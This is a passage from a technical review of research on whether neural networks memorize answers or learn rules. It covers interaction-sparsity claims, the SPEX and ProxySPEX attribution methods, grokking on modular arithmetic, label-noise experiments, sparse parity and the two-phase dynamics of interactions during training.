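Ren and colleagues list parity as an exception to their theorem, along with periodic functions such as the sine of a sum. They trained a small network to judge whether ten-digit binary strings contained an odd number of ones, and found values of p between 9.9 and 19.7. They argue that parity isn't a typical classification task, which is a reasonable argument for photograph recognition but a weaker one for arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show whether the network learned the rule, because the reported 100% accuracy is for the training strings. There were 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and only 1,024 different strings exist.

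Sparse interactions are therefore not evidence that a model has learned a rule. Ren and colleagues don't claim that they are, and they list distinguishing memorization from logical reasoning as one of four big challenges for their approach.

### SPEX: searching up to a thousand inputs

Sparsity does reduce the computation needed to measure interactions, because a few large effects can be found without checking every possible set. An input of 100 words already has about 79 million sets of up to five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used sparsity to analyse inputs of about 1,000 words. It measures Fourier coefficients instead of AND interactions, and its search method is adapted from the error-correcting codes that protect digital messages from noise.

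The method begins by running the model with a structured group of 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of a different batch of the coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many batches contain just one large coefficient.

To find out which words a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the group with some words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words are switched. For example, the coefficient for "cold" and "feet" changes sign when only "cold" is switched, but not when both words are. SPEX chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code, so that a standard decoder can identify the words from the observed signs even if some are wrong.

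SPEX does this with three groups of masks. Whenever it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every batch containing it, which may leave another batch with only one large coefficient. It repeats these steps until it finds no more coefficients.

For an input of about 100 words, this takes 3 groups × 256 masks × 41 versions, or 31,488 runs of the model. Inputs of 974 to 1,992 words take 43,008 runs. For inputs of 8 to 11 words, the planned 16,128 runs exceed the number of possible masks, so exact measurement takes fewer runs for very short inputs.

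Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small language model, judged the sentiment of 160 film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The variables were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. For the question-answering tasks, the score measured how readily the model produced its original answer.

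The researchers measured faithfulness by R², which is how much of the variation in the model's output across random masks the recovered coefficients explain. They compared SPEX with several methods, including LIME, which gives each input a separate weight and ignores interactions.

| Task and input length | Coefficients found (average) | SPEX R² | LIME R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
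| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. But on long DROP passages, the coefficients left about half of the variation unexplained. The rest could be noise, many small effects or interactions that SPEX can't find.

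SPEX is especially likely to miss high-order interactions. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, its decoder can identify sets of at most about five inputs. An exact-match lookup on 20 words would also be spread over about a million Fourier coefficients, each about a millionth of the lookup's effect. Measuring faithfulness wouldn't reveal the omission, because only about one random mask in a million leaves all 20 words visible. An explanation could have an R² of almost 1 and still miss the lookup that determines the answer to the complete prompt.

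One of the case studies looks like recall. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction, among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the original puzzle. If so, a familiar text can trigger a memorized response through only four words. But the researchers had no independent evidence of memorization, and different parts of the text misled Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which did about as badly.

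### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a high-order Fourier coefficient is large, the coefficients for its subsets are usually large too. To measure this, they listed the sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one variable at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. If the list is the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 each. {1, 3} scores ½ because {1} is on the list but {3} isn't, so the average is 7/8.

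The average was above 80% for film reviews and for matching images with captions. It was this high partly because the measure gives every single-variable coefficient a score of 1 as long as the constant is on the list. The evidence also comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, an image-and-text model, neither of which is a large text generator like today's chatbots.

ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the language model on the masked text, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs. These are decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree splits first on an input that is useful by itself, then on inputs that matter in combination with it. This suits interactions where smaller subsets of the inputs also have large effects.

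ProxySPEX can then calculate the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees. At each split on an input, half the sum of the two branches is the part that doesn't depend on that input, and half the difference is the part that does. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and can adjust their sizes with a final regression. About 200 coefficients were enough in the sentiment and captioning tests.

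The number of runs ranged from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word input. Butler and colleagues tested 20 film reviews, 50 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 image-caption pairs. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion. The explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear method. In a separate case study, the researchers used ProxySPEX to look for interactions between training examples instead of words.

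Hierarchy doesn't distinguish rules from lookups any better than sparsity does. The three-word exact-match lookup has a perfect hierarchy because its Fourier coefficients are all equally large, while parity has none because it has only one coefficient. In simulations, the trees did poorly on functions made of ten unrelated five-variable parities, because no single input had an effect on its own. They should be able to find a three-word lookup, since one random mask in eight leaves all three words visible, but the sample will almost never include a mask that leaves every word of a 20-word lookup visible.

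Another weakness of ProxySPEX is that it describes the trees, so any error in their fit carries over to the explanation. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, addressed this with ProxySHAP, which can add a correction by estimating the interactions in the part of the output that the trees miss. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. However, for Shapley interactions, which average a set's joint effect over many contexts, the upper bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1), where n is the number of inputs and k is the order of the interaction. With 100 inputs and order five, the correction would need far more than 100 million runs to be reliable. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

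### Noise can look like memorization

An AND interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output contains independent random noise, the noise in the interaction has a standard deviation 2^(k/2) times as large. A standard deviation of 0.1 per output becomes 0.2 at order two and 3.2 at order ten, and the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. Noise alone can therefore produce strong high-order effects that largely cancel, which is the pattern the hypothesis attributes to memorization.

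Kang and colleagues criticize AND interactions for this reason, and say that an earlier search algorithm based on them failed in practice. Fourier coefficients don't amplify noise in this way, and SPEX can convert them into AND interactions afterwards:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · (sum of the Fourier coefficients of S and all larger sets containing S).

But part of the problem returns, because the factor in front turns an error of 0.01 in one fifth-order coefficient into an error of 0.32 in the corresponding AND interaction.

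Ren and colleagues instead let an optimizer adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked scores, to make the interactions as small as possible. In the "cold feet" example, where the score rose by 5.0, this allows adjustments of up to 0.2. If a memorized sentence adds 0.2 to the score only when it is complete, the optimizer can remove that effect as noise.

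### The AND/OR split and the threshold

When researchers use both AND and OR interactions, they fit how the network's output is split between the two types. With ten input variables, this adds about a thousand free parameters, so some of the sparsity comes from the fitting.

The sparsity theorem doesn't cover AND and OR interactions together. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) points out that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if "masked" and "visible" swap roles, and concludes that networks should have few OR interactions too. But this argument treats each type separately. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that nobody has proved sparsity for the two together, although its experiments found only about 22 salient interactions per handwritten-digit image.

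The number of salient interactions also depends on the threshold. Parity of ten variables has 1,023 non-zero interactions, but only 386 reach 5% of the largest, and only 176 reach 10%. The threshold can also hide cancellation. If a network has one effect of +1.0, 50 of +0.04 and 50 of −0.04, the uncancelled ratio is 20% with all the effects included, but 100% after a 5% threshold removes the small ones.

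Ren and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that most effects below it are really zero, because hundreds of outputs are unlikely to add up to a tiny non-zero number by coincidence. This argument assumes the outputs are free of noise, yet in the same paper they need a procedure to remove noise.

### What the model sees when words are masked

All of these methods depend on the model's outputs for masked inputs, but researchers mask inputs in different ways. Kang and colleagues replaced words with an unknown-word token and blurred parts of images, while Ren and colleagues used fixed baseline values. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) uses a single baseline value for simplicity and notes that other researchers have proposed more sophisticated ones. The choice of mask can greatly change the measured interaction. If another mask raised the score for the fully masked "cold feet" prompt from −3.0 to −1.0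 and left the other scores unchanged, the interaction between the two words would rise from 4.3 to 6.3.

A more basic objection is that masked text can be very unlike anything the model was trained on. When ProxySPEX masks a 300-word review, it replaces about 150 words with placeholders, and the model may react to the gaps as well as to the missing words. If the model's score depends on the number of gaps, ProxySPEX can find interactions between unrelated words.

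Ren and colleagues reply that real inputs are often partly hidden, and that a well-trained network should cope with this. The argument is more convincing for a photograph of a half-hidden dog than for a paragraph full of placeholders. They also masked image regions of different sizes, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, and the interactions stayed sparse. This shows that sparsity doesn't depend on one region size, but the experiment doesn't test other baselines.

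*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes stricter standards for explanation methods in general. A method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, work on dozens of different tasks, and recover the right answer in realistic settings where researchers already know it. The paper lists SPEX, which Yu helped develop, among the language-model methods that "struggle to clear specific tiers" of this framework. To test whether SPEX or ProxySPEX can detect memorization, researchers would need a model whose memorized answers they already know, and none of the tasks in the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers provided one.

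## Grokking and label-noise experiments with known rules

Small arithmetic tasks let researchers know which answers a model memorized, which the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments did not. Addition modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. They can also plant wrong answers in the training data. If 17 + 26 = 58 appears there and the network later answers 58, it almost certainly memorized that answer, because the rule gives 43. In natural data, by contrast, new examples can share local patterns with the training data, so even high accuracy on them may come from a shortcut (Liu and Lu, 2026, *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*).

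### Grokking and the wave solution

Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It soon got every training pair right while still failing on new ones. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This happened only with regularization, meaning methods that discourage overfitting. The main runs used weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every step.

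The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on several circles, like an hour on a clock face. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by a sine and a cosine. It combines the waves for a and b using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. This gives it the angle for a + b. Each candidate answer c then gets a score of roughly

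Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over a few frequencies k.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. For the candidate answer c = 37, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and the sum is 5 (if all five frequencies have equal weight). For c = 38, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate the two candidates, but the five together separate them clearly.

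Sums of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss (the error measure used in training) much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to examine earlier stages of training. Their restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five key frequencies. Their excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs without those frequencies. They reasoned that removing the five frequencies should disable the rule but not the memorized answers, which should be spread over many frequencies.

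The network memorized for the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually switching from stored answers to the rule, even on pairs it had already memorized. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during this period. Test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized part. A network can therefore contain a working rule and still fail on new questions because the stored answers outweigh the rule's effect on the output.

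### Neurons that store and neurons that compute

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) added label noise to this kind of task. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. In the main runs, 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, had random labels. Without regularization, the network matched nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all new pairs right, so it had learned the rule as well as memorizing the wrong labels.

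Each hidden neuron has three lists of 97 weights, one for each input number and one for the possible answers. It adds the weight for the first number to the weight for the second and squares the result. If the weights follow cosine waves, squaring produces the term that addition needs:

(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

Only the cos(x + y) term is useful. In the known exact solution, the other terms have a random phase in each neuron, so they average out when there are many neurons. This means that a network that has learned the rule can still rely on a lot of cancellation, but between neurons rather than between the effects of inputs.

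To find the neurons that work this way, Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio, which physicists use to measure how concentrated something is. For a list of weights with Fourier coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, it is

Σ |c_j|⁴ / (Σ |c_j|²)².

The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, 1/2 if two are equal in size and the rest are zero, and about 0.01 if all 97 are equal in size. Each neuron's score is the average of the ratios for its three lists.

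The neurons' ratios fell into two groups. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with those with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the corrupted training pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on new pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest ratios, the network kept its memorized wrong answers but lost its accuracy on new pairs. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that neurons with low and high ratios have different functions in the network.

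Regularization changed the balance between the two groups. The outcomes for the same data and noise level were:

| Weight decay | Corrupted training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all memorized | Nearly all correct |
| 5 | Some memorized, others answered with the true sum | Nearly all correct |
| 15 | Answered with the true sum | Correct |
| 20 | Forgotten | Correct at first, then down to chance |

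At a weight decay of 15, low-ratio neurons had almost disappeared, and accuracy on the training labels was about 65% because the network gave the right answer wherever the label was wrong. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect in this network. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs, kept the low-ratio neurons but weakened them. In one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, stronger weight decay also shifted the input weights towards high ratios.

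Removing the high-ratio neurons lowered accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs as well as on new ones, so the network evidently computed many of those answers and had no separate stored copy of them. This limits what the experiment can show about contaminated tests, where the memorized answers are mostly correct, because it offers few, if any, correct memorized answers to detect.

### Concentration in the right basis

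Doshi and colleagues found that the rule and the planted errors differ in how concentrated the weights are in the Fourier basis. This difference doesn't depend on the order of interactions between tokens, which can't exceed two for either. The difference in concentration fits the earlier comparison, in which parity needed only one Fourier term and an exact-match lookup spread evenly over all of them. But the rare-word lookup also needed only one term, so concentration doesn't identify a rule in general.

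The Fourier basis also has to be the right one. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the procedure only looked messier because of how it had been analyzed. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For instance, 9 × 81 is 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which is 51 modulo 113. Ordering the numbers by exponent therefore turns the multiplication table into an addition table.

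Nguyen trained a transformer on 30% of the products. It memorized them by about epoch 500 and later reached 100% accuracy on the rest. In the ordinary basis, the Gini coefficient of its input weights, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 for a concentrated one, was 0.07. After the rearrangement it was 0.58, with four dominant frequencies. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency in the new basis, compared with none in the old. (Nguyen also reports an "inverse participation ratio", but there a lower value means more concentration, the opposite of Doshi and colleagues' convention.)

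The addition test would have misclassified this network's perfect rule as memorization. Liu and Lu encountered this problem in practice when choosing neurons by their ratio in the ordinary basis brought no noticeable improvement on noisy multiplication. The measure would presumably work better with Nguyen's rearrangement, but only someone who already understands the task would think of using it.

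*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the link between rules and single frequencies. It analyses networks with one hidden layer at the stage where each neuron learns independently. For addition with an odd modulus and squaring neurons, the only stable patterns a neuron can learn are waves of one frequency. With too little training data, neurons can instead settle into patterns that don't generalize. A high ratio is therefore a good sign of the rule in modular addition because of how that task works, and other tasks need their own analysis.

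### When the same neurons do both

Neurons no longer split cleanly when the label noise is heavier. Liu and Lu trained networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons on sums modulo 113, with as many as 80% of the training labels wrong. These networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. At the highest noise level, accuracy on new pairs was poor, which would ordinarily suggest that the networks had only memorized.

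For each neuron, Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in all three of its weight lists and deleted the rest. The filtered network had nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs, even with 80% noise. A second network built from the deleted parts kept most of the memorized errors and did badly on new pairs.

A network can learn addition from these data, even though most of the labels are wrong, because the wrong labels were random and didn't support any rival rule. They were spread over 112 possible answers, so each particular wrong answer to a sum had about a 0.7% chance of being the label, compared with 20% for the right one.

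Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by inverse participation ratio, or by a measure of each neuron's largest possible effect on the output, and kept only the best-ranked ones. This helped when there was little noise, but it always worked much less well than the filter. Applying the filter after the selection didn't recover the full benefit either, so the discarded neurons must have held useful parts of the rule. Doshi and colleagues' pruning results are compatible with this, because they pruned a network that had squaring neurons, was trained with less noise, and already answered new pairs correctly. But we can't count on neurons dividing neatly into those that store examples and those that compute the rule.

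The filter doesn't truly decompose the network, because the outputs of the two partial networks don't add up to the output of the original. It also leaves some memorization in place. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in a transformer's output layer, accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The transformer had memorized all of the planted errors, and 36.8% of them remained after filtering, even though Liu and Lu knew which basis to use.

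### Memorized errors that depend on the rule

Storage and computation are even more entangled in the two tasks that *Reason to Rote* covers. In the first, a four-layer transformer learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true one, so partly correct addition couldn't produce it. For example, the answer to 3012 + 2473 was given as 7143 instead of 5485.

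After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the true sum for nearly all of these examples, although those sums never appeared as labels. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. At the end of training, the researchers applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which first digit each layer favoured. The second-to-last layer favoured the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model therefore still computed at least part of the true sum before replacing it with the memorized answer.

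The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers erased the traces of the intermediate person from the model's internal state, the model got worse at giving both the correctly computed answers and the wrong answers it had memorized. The effect on memorized answers was smaller, but a wrong answer stored for the whole question shouldn't depend on Drew.

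This evidence suggests that a stored correction can overrule a rule, much as the exception in the invented example of the mislabeled review had to outweigh the effects of ten cheerful words. That makes cancellation plausible for memorized errors. In the addition model, one neuron's activation for 3536 + 4028 dropped from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the model give the wrong answer 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron's behaviour on other sums changed little.

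The evidence that memorization uses high-order interactions is weaker. Switching off the attention heads that read the second digits damaged the memorized answers more than the computed ones, so memorization drew on inputs that the rule hardly needed for the first digit of the sum. This fits the idea that memorized answers depend on many inputs. But losing any one input removes the whole effect of a pure AND interaction, whereas here the damage was gradual and the model could often still retrieve the answer from what remained. The experiments also switched off attention heads rather than masking inputs, and they didn't measure AND interactions or the uncancelled ratio. Someone could measure both on this model with fairly little compute, since the two four-digit numbers being added have only eight digits in total and therefore 256 masked versions.

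### What a network learns first

Nanda and colleagues' network memorized before it generalized, and the four-digit addition model did the reverse. Liu and Lu found a third pattern, in which networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones at the very start of training. They saw something similar with images of handwritten digits, where accuracy after one epoch was about 11% on wrong labels and 3% on right ones. That isn't convincing evidence of early memorization, because guessing among ten digits gives about 10%. By the second epoch, accuracy was much higher on the right labels.

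Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe memorizing and learning the rule as a race. They measured how many epochs small transformers needed to learn modular division, and how many they needed to memorize random labels with the same amount of information. The smaller models generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Larger models memorized faster, and grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule. From the measured times, Song and Ye predicted that no model size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs.

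How long a network takes to generalize depends more on the amount of training data than on the network's width. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings on modular addition and division. Doubling the share of pairs used for training cut the time to generalization by a factor of about four, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. With weight decay of 1 or more, nearly every network that finished training generalized. The formula fitted to these results leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained and covers only one type of network.

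So we can tell little about whether a particular answer comes from memory by knowing the stage of training or that the model is large enough to have stored the answer.

### Sparse parity, where the rule is high-order

Unlike modular addition, sparse parity can test the claim about order. The input is a long string of random bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits in a few hidden positions. The correct rule therefore has an interaction among all those bits, with the large, cancelling AND effects that parity always has under zero-or-one masking.

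*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that many kinds of network can learn this rule. Its broadest set of tests used strings of up to 30 bits, with two to four relevant positions. Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly, because partial knowledge of a parity is useless. The networks weren't searching at random, since some random searches would have finished early by luck and none of a million runs did. From the beginning, the training signal differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and training gradually amplifies that difference before accuracy changes.

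Most of these experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorize. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) instead uses a fixed training set of 1,000 40-bit strings, in which only three bits matter, and a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. It describes grokking as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork wins over a dense one. "Sparse" here means that few neurons take part, not that there are few interactions between inputs. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also describes an early solution that fits the training sample through many incidental patterns and misses the rule.

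Those incidental patterns could well be of lower order than the rule. Forty bits have 40 single-bit terms and 780 pairs, or 821 terms with the constant. A weighted sum of N terms can usually separate random labels for nearly 2N examples, or about 1,600 here. Parity of three bits has no correlation with any single bit or pair, so such a sum should fit its labels about as well as random ones. A network could thus memorize all 1,000 training strings using interactions of orders one and two in the Fourier basis, then learn a rule of order three. The hypothesis predicts the reverse. Testing whether trained networks memorize this way would require measuring the interactions before and after grokking.

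Adding more numbers to modular addition also produces a high-order rule. If five numbers go into the sum and one is unknown, every answer is still equally likely, so the whole effect comes from the interaction among all five. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports experiments with two to five numbers. Grokking occurred in all of them but weakened as the count rose. In a test with four numbers, a transformer still used wave features.

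### Interactions between neurons

Some grokking research measures interactions between parts of the network, which are easy to confuse with interactions between inputs. Clauw and colleagues (2024) tracked synergy between neurons during grokking, meaning information that a group of neurons carries jointly but its members don't carry separately. Such a group can be large even when the input has only two tokens, so a rise in neuron synergy isn't evidence for or against the claim that memorized answers have high-order input interactions.

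The same caution applies to *Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026), which used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The players were the components of a two-block transformer: its embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers; its attention layers, which move information between tokens; and its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Yang compared each component's contribution shortly before and after grokking in 12 runs of addition modulo 47.

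Attention already contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the memorized training answers in all 12 runs, and all three kinds of component became more useful for new pairs. This contradicts a theory that the feed-forward layers would memorize first and attention would then take over with the rule. Yang concludes that the network re-encodes its existing circuit in waves, without handing the task from one module to another. This fits the shared neurons that Liu and Lu report better than separate compartments for memory and rules, though the result depends on how the experiment replaces the components it switches off.

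### From small tasks to large models

The wave solution can also appear when a model learns from images instead of tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that groks modular addition from pictures, using periodic features. The task is still modular addition, though, so the solution to look for was already known.

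Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. In 2023, Google's PAIR research group also wrote that it wasn't yet clear how to apply such techniques to the largest models. The techniques also depend on knowing a suitable basis. For addition, researchers knew that waves were the right one, and for multiplication they needed the rearrangement by exponents. Nobody has a comparable basis for questions about history or law, where a correct answer may combine stored facts with several kinds of inference.

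Memorization is also unusually easy to see in label-noise experiments, because planted errors disagree with the rule and researchers can count how many remain after each intervention. Memorized correct answers are harder to detect. To study them on a small task, researchers could repeat some correctly labelled examples many times in training, then check whether their measure can distinguish those examples from new ones the network answers correctly.

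## How interactions change as ordinary networks begin to overfit

Nobody can write down the exact rule for recognizing a bird in a photograph, so researchers can't separate an image classifier's stored answers from its computed ones as they can in modular addition. They can still detect overfitting, when the loss on training data keeps falling but the loss on test data falls more slowly or starts to rise. The gap between the two losses shows how much of the improvement fails to carry over to new examples. Quanshi Zhang's group has published several papers on how interactions change as this gap opens.

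### Which interactions carry over to test data

Zhou and colleagues asked whether the interactions a network uses on training examples also appear on test examples. They took all the interactions of one order within one category, such as images of the digit 7, and averaged each interaction's effect over the training images and then over the test images. To compare the two lists of averages, they used the Jaccard similarity:

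Σ min(training, test) / Σ max(training, test).

The similarity is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Positive and negative effects count separately. Suppose one interaction averages +2.0 in training and +1.5 in testing, and another averages +0.5 in training and +1.0 in testing. The similarity is (1.5 + 0.5)/(2.0 + 1.0), or about 0.67. If the second interaction's test average were −0.5 instead, the similarity would be 1.5/3.0, or 0.5.

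The networks were seven-layer models for census records and television news data, and three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20) for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Low-order interactions usually had higher similarity than high-order ones.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to noise. In the simplest case of their theorem, an interaction of order k is a product of k inputs, and its variance under random noise is (1 + r²)^k − 1, where r is the size of the noise relative to the distance between an input and its baseline value. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 at order one, about 2 at order five and about 8 at order ten. High-order interactions also changed sign more often when the researchers added adversarial perturbations, small changes to the input designed to fool the network.

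But this explanation applies to any product of many inputs, including a correct rule such as parity. It also suggests a problem with the similarity measure, because noisier effects have noisier averages. Two long lists of pure noise would have a similarity of only about 0.17, even if the network generalized perfectly. Comparing two halves of the test set would show how much of the decline comes from noise.

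Their label-noise experiment is more persuasive because they controlled how many labels were wrong. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained with more wrong labels usually had stronger high-order interactions on the training images. This is evidence that having to memorize errors strengthens these interactions, but it doesn't show what happens when the memorized answers are correct.

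Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network on a function of ten on-off inputs that equals 1 only when every input in a chosen set is on. When the set was small, the network learned the interaction directly. When the set was large, the network first learned a mixture of lower-order interactions and later removed them. With all ten inputs in the set, this function would be the exact-match lookup, so a network can have mostly low-order interactions while it is learning to store a complete pattern. The experiment shows how hard high-order interactions are to learn, but it can't show how well they generalize because the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs.

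### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked the interactions throughout training. They trained versions of LeNet, AlexNet and VGG on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 categories) and cropped photographs of birds. They also trained two small versions of the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the network DGCNN to recognize 3D shapes. Each network was trained for 512 epochs.

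For each example, the researchers measured the interactions among ten variables, which were tokens for text and patches of an early layer's output for images. They masked the patches by setting them to zero.

Untrained networks had mostly middle-order interactions, as random noise would produce. If every interaction is noise of the same typical size, the total strength at each order grows with the number of possible input sets of that size, which is largest at the middle orders. Zhang and colleagues compare the resulting shape to a spindle, thick in the middle and thin at both ends.

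In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions faded and low-order interactions grew, until the network had mostly low-order ones. In the second phase, it gradually added interactions of higher and higher order. The gap between test and training loss stayed small throughout the first phase and widened rapidly soon after the second began. All the networks showed this pattern.

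The match in timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers set the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the loss gap began to grow, then observed that the interactions looked different before and after it. A stronger test would be to locate the change from the interactions alone and check whether it falls at the epoch where the loss gap began to grow.

Zhang and colleagues also note that test accuracy kept rising in the second phase. In their account, the network learns useful and overfitted features at the same time. The appearance of higher-order interactions therefore doesn't mark the point where further training starts to lower test accuracy.

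In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the two phases again in VGG-16, which they trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. After eight epochs the interactions were mostly of orders one and two, and the middle and high orders grew later. The researchers measured this on 200 validation images, which the network never trained on, so it can't have stored answers for them. The growth could be a side effect of patterns the network stored for its training images, or it could come from complex features that help on new images.

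### A theory of the two phases

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation for why networks learn low-order interactions first. It models a partly trained network as one fitted to reproduce the finished network's outputs on every masked version of an example, but with noise in its parameters. This noise makes each interaction's trigger unreliable. For an interaction of order k, the trigger's variance is 2^k σ², where σ² is the noise level. The paper assumes that σ² falls as training proceeds.

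For a single interaction considered by itself, the best fit under these assumptions is

learned effect = final effect / (1 + 4^k σ²).

One factor of 2^k comes from the noise. The other comes in because only one in 2^k masked versions leaves all k variables visible, so a high-order interaction rarely improves the fit. The table shows how much of the final effect the network would have learned at two noise levels.

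| Order | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 13% |

The full solution treats all the interactions together, but it also suppresses high-order interactions most when the noise is strong. In this theory, the network loses its initial random interactions during the first phase and reaches the best fit under strong noise. It then follows the best fit as the noise declines in the second phase.

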